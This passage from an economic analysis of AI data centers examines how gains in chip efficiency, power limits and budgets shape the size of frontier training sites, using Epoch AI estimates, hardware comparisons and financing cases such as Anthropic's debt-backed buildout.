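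Some of the facility's cost, such as land, doesn't rise in proportion to power, so 28% is probably a little high. The servers' lifetime affects the share more. If they last only three years, Epoch AI puts the site's yearly cost at $13 billion, and the share that depends on power drops to about 18%. If they last seven years, the yearly cost is $7 billion and the share is about 34%. These figures are for a site planned from scratch. An owner who already has the building and the grid connection has paid for most of what depends on power, and has good reason to use it fully.

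### Why power has grown in step with spending

In Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer data, hardware cost and power grew at almost the same rate, 1.9 and 2.0 times a year. Performance grew 2.5 times a year, so performance per dollar grew about 1.32 times a year, almost the same as the 1.34 for performance per watt. In the model, power kept pace with cost because hardware cost and energy per operation fell together, as in the third row of the table. Watts per dollar therefore hardly changed, and power grew as budgets did.

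Two Nvidia chips show the same pattern. Cottier and colleagues list the V100 at $11,458 in 2018, with 125 trillion operations per second, and the A100 at $15,000 in 2020, with 312 trillion. Nvidia rates these versions at 300 W and 400 W. From the V100 to the A100, the chip cost per operation fell by 48% and the energy per operation by 47%. A buyer with $1 million could have bought V100s rated at 26 kW in total or A100s rated at 27 kW.

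The A100 did much more arithmetic than the V100 for moderately more money and power, so price and energy per operation both fell. Future gains may not take this form. A chip that did the same amount of arithmetic as its predecessor for the same price, but used a tenth of the power, would lower only the energy per operation.

Cost and power grew less closely together over the whole period than the averages suggest. Colossus cost about $7 billion in 2025 dollars, 35 times as much as Summit's roughly $200 million, but it needed only 23 times as much power. By this comparison, watts per dollar fell by a third in six years. Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their cost figures to be within a factor of three of the true value, and they note that public projects like Summit often get larger discounts, which would exaggerate the fall. They also estimate most costs and most power figures from the same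 chip counts, so an error in a count shifts both in the same direction.

### What a better processor leaves untouched

So far, e has meant the whole site's energy use per operation. New kinds of chips would mostly save energy in the processor, but GPUs draw only about 40% of an AI data center's power (41 MW of a 100 MW site).

If a new processor did the GPUs' work with no power and nothing else changed, the site would still need 59 MW, a 1.7-fold saving. If cooling and losses also shrank in proportion to the computing equipment's load, it would need 43 MW, a 2.3-fold saving, which is the most that improving the processor alone could achieve. With cooling and losses shrinking in this way, a processor ten times as efficient as a GPU would bring the site down to 48 MW, so the next tenfold gain would save only about 5 MW more. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, with the rest of the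 site corresponding to the sequential steps.

Epoch AI uses a nearly identical ratio to estimate the power of all the world's AI chips, multiplying their rated power by 2.5. Both figures are based on the same Nvidia systems, though, so one doesn't confirm the other. Cooling is the least certain part. With the 14% overhead in Epoch AI's cost model instead of 40%, GPUs would draw about half of the site's power. The 2.3-fold limit would stay the same because it assumes cooling shrinks with the load.

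This limit changes the most extreme result in the table. If a processor is a hundred times as efficient as a GPU and costs the same per operation, but the rest of the data center is ordinary, the site's energy per operation falls only 2.3-fold. At a fixed budget, a 1 GW site would shrink to about 450–520 MW. Shrinking it to 11–14 MW would also require hundredfold savings in memory, networking and cooling.

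A similar limit applies to cost. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the logic dies that do an AI chip's arithmetic made up 13% of its component cost, while memory made up 63%. Even if a new technology made these dies free, most of the component cost would remain.

### Computing with light and inside memory

An ordinary chip spends much of its energy moving a model's parameters, or weights, between memory and the circuits that multiply them. Analog in-memory hardware leaves the weights in place, storing each one as the electrical conductance of a tiny device in a grid (*Making Analog Training Scale*, 2026). The inputs arrive as voltages, each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along the wires. In this way, the grid multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers, the main operation in AI.

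Photonic hardware does this multiplication by sending light through adjustable optical parts. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hardware uses energy mainly where signals enter and leave, so its energy use grows with the number of inputs rather than the number of multiplications. A 100 × 100 matrix involves 10,000 multiplications but only 100 inputs and 100 outputs.

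The efficiency gains in the core of such a chip can be large. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites an analog in-memory accelerator that does 128 trillion operations per second per watt, about 26 times the 5 trillion for digital arithmetic at the same voltage and a similar manufacturing generation. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) puts the advantage of adding numbers in analog form at about tenfold.

Most of what is left goes to converters. The rest of the computer is digital, so a converter has to measure each analog result and turn it back into bits. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a converter's power doubles with every extra bit of precision, so an 8-bit result takes 16 times as much power as a 4-bit one. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes an "ADC wall", where converting analog results to digital uses more energy and chip area than the analog computation.

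Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, included the converters and lasers. The first two rows below are for chips that companies have built, and the others are upper limits from their simulations:

| Hardware | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|
| IBM Hermes, analog in-memory | 9.76 |
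| Lightmatter, part optical and part electronic | 0.81 |
| Photonic, ring resonators | up to 15 |
| Photonic, interferometer meshes | up to 10 |
| Photonic, crossbar arrays | up to 0.4 |

According to its data sheet, Nvidia's B200 reaches about 4.5 on the same scale with 8-bit numbers, so the best simulated photonic design is about three times as efficient as a current GPU. This comparison is biased toward the photonic design because the simulations assume ideal passive optics and weights with only about 4 bits of precision. They also leave out the digital memory that feeds the processor, whereas the GPU's power rating includes its memory.

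Zhu and colleagues call such extras a "system tax" and warn that moving data can take more energy than computing with it. The problem can get worse in larger accelerators. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) finds that a poor arrangement does little harm with 64 processing elements, but with 1,024 it can increase memory traffic by orders of magnitude.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis in which optical hardware for language models saved energy mainly with large models and large batches of data, because the fixed energy used for conversion was spread over more work. Such hardware would suit a leading developer better than someone with a small hidden cluster. The same survey notes that Lightmatter's recent products mostly use light to connect chips, not to compute. Better connections can reduce the network's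 power use, but they also make it easier to use more chips in one training run.

### Hardware for running models or for training them

Most of this hardware is meant for inference, the running of finished models. One reason is commercial: inference at scale can account for more than 90% of a model's total energy and cost, according to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. Inference is also technically easier because the weights stay fixed, so an operator can calibrate the analog devices once and use them many times. Training changes the weights constantly, which wears the devices out. Training calculations also tolerate less analog noise, according to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025).

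Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change, is difficult on analog chips because it sends error signals backward through the model's layers, and mismatched analog devices distort them. Digital circuits can do the sensitive steps, but then the chip needs converters between every pair of layers, which bring back the overhead that analog computing was supposed to avoid. One alternative, equilibrium propagation, treats the network as a physical system that settles into a state of minimum energy. Training runs the same circuit twice, so it needs no separate circuitry for the backward step.

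According to *Making Analog Training Scale*, most studies that actually train on analog in-memory hardware have so far used models with at most a few million parameters. Llama 3 405B has roughly 100,000 times as many.

Hardware that only runs models would not change how much power a conventional training run uses, but it could affect training indirectly. Reasoning models learn partly from answers they generate themselves, and efficient inference chips could produce those answers. A company that served its customers with less power could also use the power it saved for training.

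The price of optical processors at scale is unknown. Chip area is a rough guide, since manufacturers pay for each wafer they process. According to figures from Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, Lightmatter's processor needs 33 times as much area as IBM's for the same speed. But manufacturers can make many optical parts on older production lines, which cost less per wafer.

Price matters because energy savings alone are worth little to a buyer. If electricity is 5% of the cost of computation, even a hundredfold energy saving lowers the total only if the hardware cost per operation rises by less than about 5%. If power and cooling equipment are included, so that 30% of the cost depends on power use, the limit is about 42%. If new hardware cut the site's energy per operation tenfold but cost twice as much per operation, a fixed budget would buy 52–70% as much computation as before and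 use 5–7% of the power. A company competing to train the best model would turn that down unless it couldn't get more electricity, but a government hiding a training site might accept it.

### How far budgets must grow to cancel a saving

The cost model also gives the budget that would restore a site's old power. If s is the share of cost that depends on watts, energy per operation falls by a factor of g, and hardware cost per operation falls by a factor of h, then

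**budget needed ÷ old budget = s + (1 − s) × g/h**

| New hardware | Budget needed at 5% | Budget needed at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site 100 times as efficient, same hardware cost | 95× | 70× |
| Whole site 100 times as efficient, hardware 10 times cheaper | 9.6× | 7.3× |
| Only the processor 100 times as efficient, same hardware cost | 2.2× | 1.9× |
| Only the processor 100 times as efficient, all hardware 10 times cheaper | 0.27× | 0.46× |

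In the last row, the price of hardware falls much faster than the site's energy per operation. With an unchanged budget, the site's power would grow 2.2- to 3.7-fold, even though each operation would use less than half as much energy as before. A developer could therefore cut spending by half and still need a bigger site.

If spending on the leading systems kept growing 1.9 times a year, and ordinary progress kept lowering hardware cost and energy use together, the growth in spending would cancel the saving in the third row in just over a year. The saving in the first row would last about seven years, if budgets could grow for that long. A developer would have to spend $600–800 billion a year, instead of $8.5 billion, to fill a 1 GW site with the first row's hardware.

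## What happens to efficiency gains when a site's power supply is fixed?

A developer with money to spare may still be unable to get more electricity. Its site has a grid connection or a set of generators of a certain size, and the developer installs as many chips as they can run. The power identity then becomes:

**training compute = power × compute per watt × run duration**

With power fixed, every gain in compute per watt becomes extra computation. Suppose a site has 1 GW of IT power and about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly the ratio at Colossus 2. At 40% utilization it does 4.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 116 days. The owner then replaces all the hardware with something more efficient:

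| Hardware | H100-equivalents | IT power | Operations in 116 days | IT power to repeat the original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 million | 1,000 MW | 4.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,000 MW |
| 1.4 times as efficient | 1.7 million | 1,000 MW | 6.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 714 MW |
| Twice as efficient | 2.4 million | 1,000 MW | 9.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 500 MW |

The rebound is exactly 100% in both refits. This is weak evidence about demand, because the owner might have bought even more computation if there had been enough power to run it.

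Power saved on cooling also goes to computation, because the grid connection limits the whole site. If a site with a 1 GW connection cuts its total power needs from 1.4 to 1.2 times its IT power, its IT power can rise from 714 to 833 MW, enough for 17% more chips of the same kind. Epoch AI usually uses the 1.2 figure for the biggest cloud companies.

The owner must also be able to afford the refit. If the price per operation stayed the same, filling the site with hardware twice as efficient would cost about $48 billion instead of $24 billion, and hardware 100 times as efficient would cost $2.4 trillion. Long before efficiency rose that far, the owner's budget would become the limit, and the site's power use would depend on spending.

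### What a scarce megawatt is worth

If power is plentiful, a more efficient chip saves its owner little money. In Epoch AI's cost model, a 1 GW data center costs about $0.6 billion a year in electricity and $5.8 billion a year in computing hardware, with the purchase price spread over the hardware's life. Halving the electricity bill would justify paying only about 5% more for hardware per operation.

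If power is scarce, chips that are twice as efficient let the owner sell twice as much computation. Let R be the site's yearly revenue, H the yearly cost of ordinary hardware and g the efficiency gain. An owner choosing between the two kinds of hardware should prefer the efficient kind if it costs less than

**H + (g − 1) × R**

per year. Dividing by g gives the most the owner should pay for the same amount of computation. A similar calculation shows how efficient a rival's chips would have to be if the rival gave them away:

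| Yearly revenue from 1 GW | Highest premium per operation for chips twice as efficient | Relative efficiency at which free chips break even with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion, just covering costs | 23% | 32% |
| $15 billion | 79% | 61% |
| $30 billion | 209% | 81% |

These figures are based on selling the extra computation at the old price. If every owner refitted at once, prices would probably fall, and so would the premium.

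Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, uses this argument to sell chips. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of a March conference speech, he says that every data center is "power constrained" and that a 1 GW site "will never become two". He concludes that chips with the wrong design are not cheap enough even if they are free. Later that year, he told customers at a Taiwan trade show that performance per watt "is your revenues", according to CEOInterviews' *Jensen Huang on energy efficiency*.

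According to the table, Huang is right about free chips if a gigawatt earns $30 billion a year and the free chips are less than 81% as efficient. If the site only covers its costs, free chips are the better deal even at a third of the efficiency. Huang also puts the cost of an empty 1 GW site at about $40 billion over 15 years. Epoch AI's estimates imply about $14 billion for the facility, or $28 billion with 15 years of operating costs. Most of those operating costs are for electricity that an empty site wouldn't use.

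A chipmaker can also capture the value of scarce power by raising its prices. Huang compares Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, with its predecessor, Blackwell. In his example, an operator that divides its power equally among four classes of customer, from free to premium, earns five times as much per gigawatt with Rubin. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, objects that revenue per gigawatt leaves out the cost of the equipment. Since Nvidia tends to price chips by their value to the buyer, Lockwood expects that Rubin might cost nearly five times as much per watt.

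That would make money the limit again. Each gigawatt requires $24 billion of computing equipment and $14 billion of facility, so a fivefold rise in equipment prices would raise the total cost from $38 billion to $134 billion. A developer with $38 billion could then build only about 280 MW. But Huang's example is about serving customers, and a developer might not value Rubin as highly for training.

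### Is electricity really the limit?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, assumes that electricity is the main limit on American computing capacity. In 2025 Anthropic, which needs the power itself, forecast that the US AI sector would require at least 50 GW by 2028 and called supplying it "a significant challenge".

According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*, the United States has a shortage of grid connections rather than of energy. Grid operators must study how each new power plant or data center will change the flow of power, and they have a long backlog. The median wait to connect a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

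Equipment is scarce too. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips had all tightened over the previous year. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that transformers now take four or five years to arrive, up from two to two and a half, and that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that AI-focused data centers will triple their power use by 2030, even though the energy needed per AI task is falling at an unprecedented rate.

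Many developers plan to generate their own power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity for individual data centers, about nine times the total power of all the sites in Epoch AI's database. Much of this capacity may never be built. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage, and gas plants cannot easily match the sudden swings in an AI site's demand without batteries.

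xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has gone ahead anyway. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 gas turbines in May 2026 satellite images of the company's site in Southaven, Mississippi. Civil-rights and environmental groups had already sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines there without permits. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

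Researchers at Epoch AI think power is a less serious bottleneck than most people believe. Ostrovsky concedes that grid connections have held companies back, but argues that anyone who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, since it costs so much less. In Epoch AI's cost model, doubling the price of electricity raises the yearly cost of a 1 GW site by only about 7%. Leaving the site's hardware idle for a year wastes about $5.8 billion, which would cover the extra cost of doubled electricity prices for almost ten years.

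Some buyers can also pay to get power sooner. Ostrovsky gives the example of a 140 MW data center that xAI brought online in 122 days with gas turbines. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), workers began clearing land for xAI's later and larger site, Colossus 2, in February 2025. Its IT power nearly quadrupled in eight months, from 239 MW in October to 946 MW the following June.

Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers partially shut down at peak times, which would cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%. Operators would presumably do this already if it were easy. Developers could also link several smaller sites to get around local power limits.

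Power is probably not the only limit Amazon considers when choosing chips for its New Carlisle site. With Colossus 2's computing capacity per megawatt, the site would have 1.2 million H100-equivalents instead of about 820,000. Amazon would have little reason to give up a third of the site's possible output unless the price or supply of chips also mattered. The real loss may be smaller, because H100-equivalents don't account for differences in memory and networking.

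Huang himself said that rental prices were rising for Nvidia's Ampere chips, which are about six years old, and credited software that keeps old chips useful. But if owners could buy all the new chips they wanted and lacked only power, they would have a strong reason to scrap Ampere chips to free up power for new ones. The rising rents suggest that computing hardware is scarce too.

On balance, power limits a site from month to month, but the largest developers can often buy more within a year or two. The industry as a whole is less able to do so, because if factories can make only so many turbines this year, the highest bidders get them and everyone else waits. A shortage could therefore limit total US computing capacity without stopping the largest site from growing.

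### What a megawatt yields at Horinger

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows roughly how much computation a site loses by using less efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. That is about 480 per megawatt, or 40% of the roughly 1,180 per megawatt at Colossus 2. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity. With its present chips, Horinger would need 2.3 GW to match Colossus 2.

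In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) inferred the buildings' power capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips filled them. They estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B.

The estimate's 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the 170 MW figure is right, a megawatt at Horinger supports 18% to 71% as many H100-equivalents as a megawatt at Colossus 2.

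A comparison of the companies' own systems supports the middle of that range. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kW, while Nvidia's GB200 cabinet with 72 GPUs draws 145 kW. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* that the Huawei system is about 2.3 times less efficient, so it does about 43% as much work per watt.

Horinger probably isn't power-limited. Tom's Hardware describes energy in China as abundant, with electricity prices down by nearly 40% in three years. Epoch AI took into account reports that only about 76% of server racks in the Horinger district are in use, so the buildings probably have spare cooling capacity. A shortage of chips or customers would explain the unused racks better than a shortage of electricity.

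If chips rather than power are the limit, equally fast chips that needed less power would reduce the site's power draw, because Huawei couldn't get extra chips to use up the saving. Huawei's next chips may not bring such a saving. Epoch AI expects a building with Ascend 950 chips to add 135 MW in early 2028 but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, about 270 per megawatt.

### Old sites when power is scarce and when it isn't

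An owner that has already paid for its chips has less reason to buy more efficient ones than an owner filling an empty site, because the extra revenue alone has to cover the whole cost of the new hardware. If the price per operation stays the same, filling a 1 GW site with chips 1.4 times as efficient costs about $8.1 billion a year and adds 40% to revenue, so replacement pays off only if the site already earns more than $20 billion a year. Chips twice as efficient cost $11.6 billion a year and double the revenue, so replacement pays off if the site already earns more than $11.6 billion a year.

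At the recent pace of 40% a year, efficiency doubles in about two years. The owner of a power-limited site earning $15 billion per gigawatt would therefore wait about two years to refit. Selling the old chips would make an earlier refit worthwhile.

According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), xAI added 30,000 B200s to the 200,000 original chips at its Colossus 1 data center in July 2025, bringing the site to 340 MW and 276,000 H100-equivalents. The new chips supplied about 1,230 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 720 for the old ones.

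Refitting all of Colossus 1 at the newer ratio of computing capacity to power would raise its capacity to about 417,000 H100-equivalents with no extra power. SpaceXAI instead kept the old chips, built Colossus 2 and, in May 2026, agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1. Google's Papillion site held the power record in August 2024, and its estimated computing capacity was also unchanged in May 2026. This is weaker evidence, because satellite images wouldn't show whether Google had swapped chips indoors.

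Keeping old chips makes sense when an owner can get power elsewhere, because the old chips then don't use power that better ones need. They can run for as long as they earn more than their electricity and upkeep cost. The new hardware goes into a new site, which adds to total power use and may be the largest yet. If power became harder to get, replacing chips at existing sites would be more attractive, and the largest sites could stop growing while their computing capacity kept rising. Owners would have little reason to abandon a site with a working grid connection while others were waiting years for one.

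Easier access to power would also give developers less reason to buy efficient chips. The premium worth paying for chips twice as efficient would fall back toward the 5% justified by savings on electricity, or somewhat more if the owner could also build a smaller facility. Some developers would then choose cheaper, less efficient chips, and their sites would need more power for each unit of computation.

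## What could stop savings from being spent on larger training runs?

At a site with a fixed power supply, every efficiency gain goes into more computation. Developers could still stop reinvesting their savings if larger runs stopped producing better models, if customers lost interest in better models, or if developers lacked the money, chips or legal permission for larger runs. Most of these changes would stop the largest training site from growing, but few would shrink it.

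That is because chips are getting cheaper and more energy-efficient at similar rates, so a fixed budget buys roughly the same number of megawatts each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the gain in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. The historical rate is about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If 30% of a site's cost depends on its power, the cost model gives these yearly changes in the power of the largest site a developer can afford:

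| Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute per watt | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 90% | Up 49% | Up 40% | Up 98% |
| Flat | Up 49% | Up 40% | Up 4% |
| Flat | Up 30% | Up 40% | Down 5% |
| Down 20% | Up 49% | Up 40% | Down 16% |
| Flat | Up 30% | Up 100% | Down 27% |

The first row is close to the recent trend. In the second and third rows, where spending is flat, power is only about a quarter higher or lower after five years. Power would fall steeply only if budgets shrank or hardware's energy use fell much faster than its price.

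The industry's total power use would respond even more slowly, because each year's new equipment adds to what is already running. Suppose capital spending grows by 70% a year and then stays flat, and equipment lasts five years. If each dollar spent keeps adding the same number of watts, total power use still rises about 2.2-fold over the next four years before it levels off.

### Demand levels off

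Computing's share of US GDP fell after the dot-com crash of 2000, but as Barnett points out in his essay for Epoch AI, the industry still grew modestly in absolute terms. If AI followed that path, the largest site would probably stay about the same size.

There is little sign yet in investment that demand for AI is saturating. Spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, Epoch AI reports. The estimate counts all computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend as AI spending, so it may include some ordinary office equipment. Companies are also building in the hope of future customers, so high spending doesn't rule out saturation. Computing's share of GDP was at its highest in 2000, just before the dot-com crash.

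Revenue is better evidence of what customers want. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Growth may already be slowing, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, but the dates and figures are too uncertain to be sure.

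You and Bye offer two interpretations of this record. The success of coding agents may have caused a single spurt of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023, or each new level of ability may open another market. Either way, the two companies' revenue can't keep tripling every year for long, because it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

Revenue could also keep rising for a while after models stopped improving, as more people adopted the existing ones. An earlier sign of saturation would be chip rental prices falling faster than they normally do when newer chips arrive. Instead, Epoch AI estimated in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% so far in 2026.

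Even in a saturated market, a developer might keep its training budget the same to avoid losing customers to a rival with a better model. The largest site would then stay about the same size. It would shrink only if the leading developers cut their budgets, for example because customers could no longer tell the best model from the second best.

### Larger runs bring smaller improvements

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 after a very large pre-training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports widespread disappointment with the model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. That August OpenAI released GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably took less computation to train, which would be a first for the GPT series.

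Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new methods of post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Developers had typically used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. With the new methods, they could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that would have cost $202 million to train, including $2 million for post-training, could now cost $22 million.

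OpenAI did not put the whole saving into a larger final run, so for this one model the rebound in training compute was below 100%. Epoch AI's explanation is that using the new methods on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and practice tasks than OpenAI had time to prepare, and competition put pressure on it to release something soon. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development (R&D) still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

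Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap with pre-training in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would roughly double the total for the whole run. On this reasoning, GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Public data don't yet show whether growth resumed. Epoch AI still reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but it has limited data on closed models released since early 2025. The best models had also fallen behind the largest runs in training compute. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while growth of fivefold a year would have made the largest runs more than 50 times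 larger over that period.

The number of parameters in frontier models has grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after rising more than 100-fold in the previous two years, according to the market research firm Omdia (Cyprus Mail, *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum*, 2026). This is weak evidence about the size of training runs, because a developer can train a model of the same size on more data, which takes more computation.

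Training data may also run short. Wiesner and colleagues expect reasoning models to avoid a shortage by generating their own, but Epoch AI is less certain, because someone has to build the practice tasks and the software that scores them. Both can be right, since answers are much easier to check in mathematics and coding than in most office work.

Models are improving faster than before. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But these gains come from methods, data and computation combined, so they don't show how much of the improvement a developer would lose by keeping its training runs at the same size.

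The frontier facility could shrink if returns fell so sharply that developers found no benefit in training beyond some number of operations. Each improvement in compute per watt would then reduce the power needed for the largest run, by about 29% a year at the recent rate. Evidence of this would be several generations of leading models with flat or falling training compute, from developers that had plenty of unused capacity. GPT-5's training compute fits this pattern, but OpenAI was short of both time and computation.

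### Computation moves to experiments and customers

The final training run for a released model is already a small part of what developers spend on computation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of released models with total R&D compute spending at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they listed on the stock market.

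| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The final training runs' shares are uncertain. MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is hard to estimate. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

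Serving customers, or inference, also takes a large share of AI companies' computation. OpenAI split its computation about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after devoting a larger share to R&D in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and other R&D in 2025, and the company's reported profit margin implies that it spent about $2.7 billion on inference.

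If OpenAI's final training runs still used about 10% of its R&D computation in 2025, they used about 5% of its total computation. That is far below the one-third share that Epoch AI gave for training in its work with EPRI on the industry's power use. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of data center capacity, and 5% of that is 95 MW running all year. If a single four-month run used all of that energy, it would need about 285 MW, or 15% of the company's capacity.

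A developer's total footprint can grow quickly while its largest training run stays the same size. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it tripled once more while the share used for final training runs fell by two-thirds, those runs would use as much power as before. Inference doesn't need to happen in one place, so the additional power could go to many mid-sized sites.

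Customer demand gives developers a strong reason to shift computation away from training. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand, so paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. In those conditions, a chip used for training can't serve those customers. Developers also increasingly need computation for experiments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), an analysis of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. That work could require many experiments, though it could also show which very large training runs were worth doing.

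The distinction between inference and training is also becoming less clear. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. Denain and Wu assume that chips run well below their pre-training utilization in this stage, so the same computation takes more chips or more time. A training run could therefore need more power even if its compute stayed the same.

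A shift to inference is easier to reverse than a fall in the returns to training. A developer with several gigawatts of chips serving customers can reassign some of them to a larger training run if it finds a method that makes good use of them and the connections between them are fast enough. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that developers were still building data centers while growth in training compute slowed, which left more room for a sudden jump in training compute.

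### Money runs out

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle once paid for their data centers with the cash their businesses brought in, but that is becoming impossible. Epoch AI found that their combined capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by only 23%. If these trends continue, capital spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 and be almost twice as large two years later.

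Capital spending can quickly use up a company's spare cash. Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion in the 12 months to March 2026 from about $26 billion a year earlier, The Next Web (2026) reported. Its operating cash flow rose by 30% over the same period.

None of this forces the companies to stop. All five are profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its life. They can borrow, sell shares or lease equipment, and FactSet (2026) found that they increasingly do. How much they can spend then depends on how much funding outsiders will provide.

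Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests this with Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. By the following August, companies involved in the program had arranged nearly $50 billion of debt:

- A company created for the purpose can borrow $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If it defaults, the lenders can recover money from the equipment, and the chipmaker Broadcom covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.
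- Developers of five data centers borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the sites for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Lenders provided $4.5 billion of the chip financing without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

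The case is good evidence that a fast-growing developer can borrow far more than it earns in a year. It's weaker evidence about the whole industry, because most of the debt depends on guarantees from Broadcom and Google. Google's parent, Alphabet, is one of the five companies whose spending is approaching their cash flow. If many developers defaulted at once, the guarantors would have to pay while their own sales were falling.

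Anthropic's commitments also depend on much more growth. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion of computing commitments. At the third-quarter rate of nearly $10 billion, spending $800 billion would take 20 years. Lenders accept such plans because revenue has grown so fast, so money would most likely run out soon after demand fell short of expectations.

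Economic growth sets a more distant limit. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The leading developers may use a much larger share of the world's AI chips within a few years. If that share can then grow no further, Epoch AI calculates that fourfold yearly growth in their computing would require total spending to more than double each year. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, growth in the leading developers' computing would have to slow.

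Early signs of a financing limit would be lenders asking for much higher interest on unguaranteed debt, or suppliers refusing to guarantee more debt. A collapse in lending would stop the construction of new sites, but creditors would want to rent out the existing ones, perhaps cheaply. A surviving developer could still do a very large training run in one of them.

### Chips and memory run short

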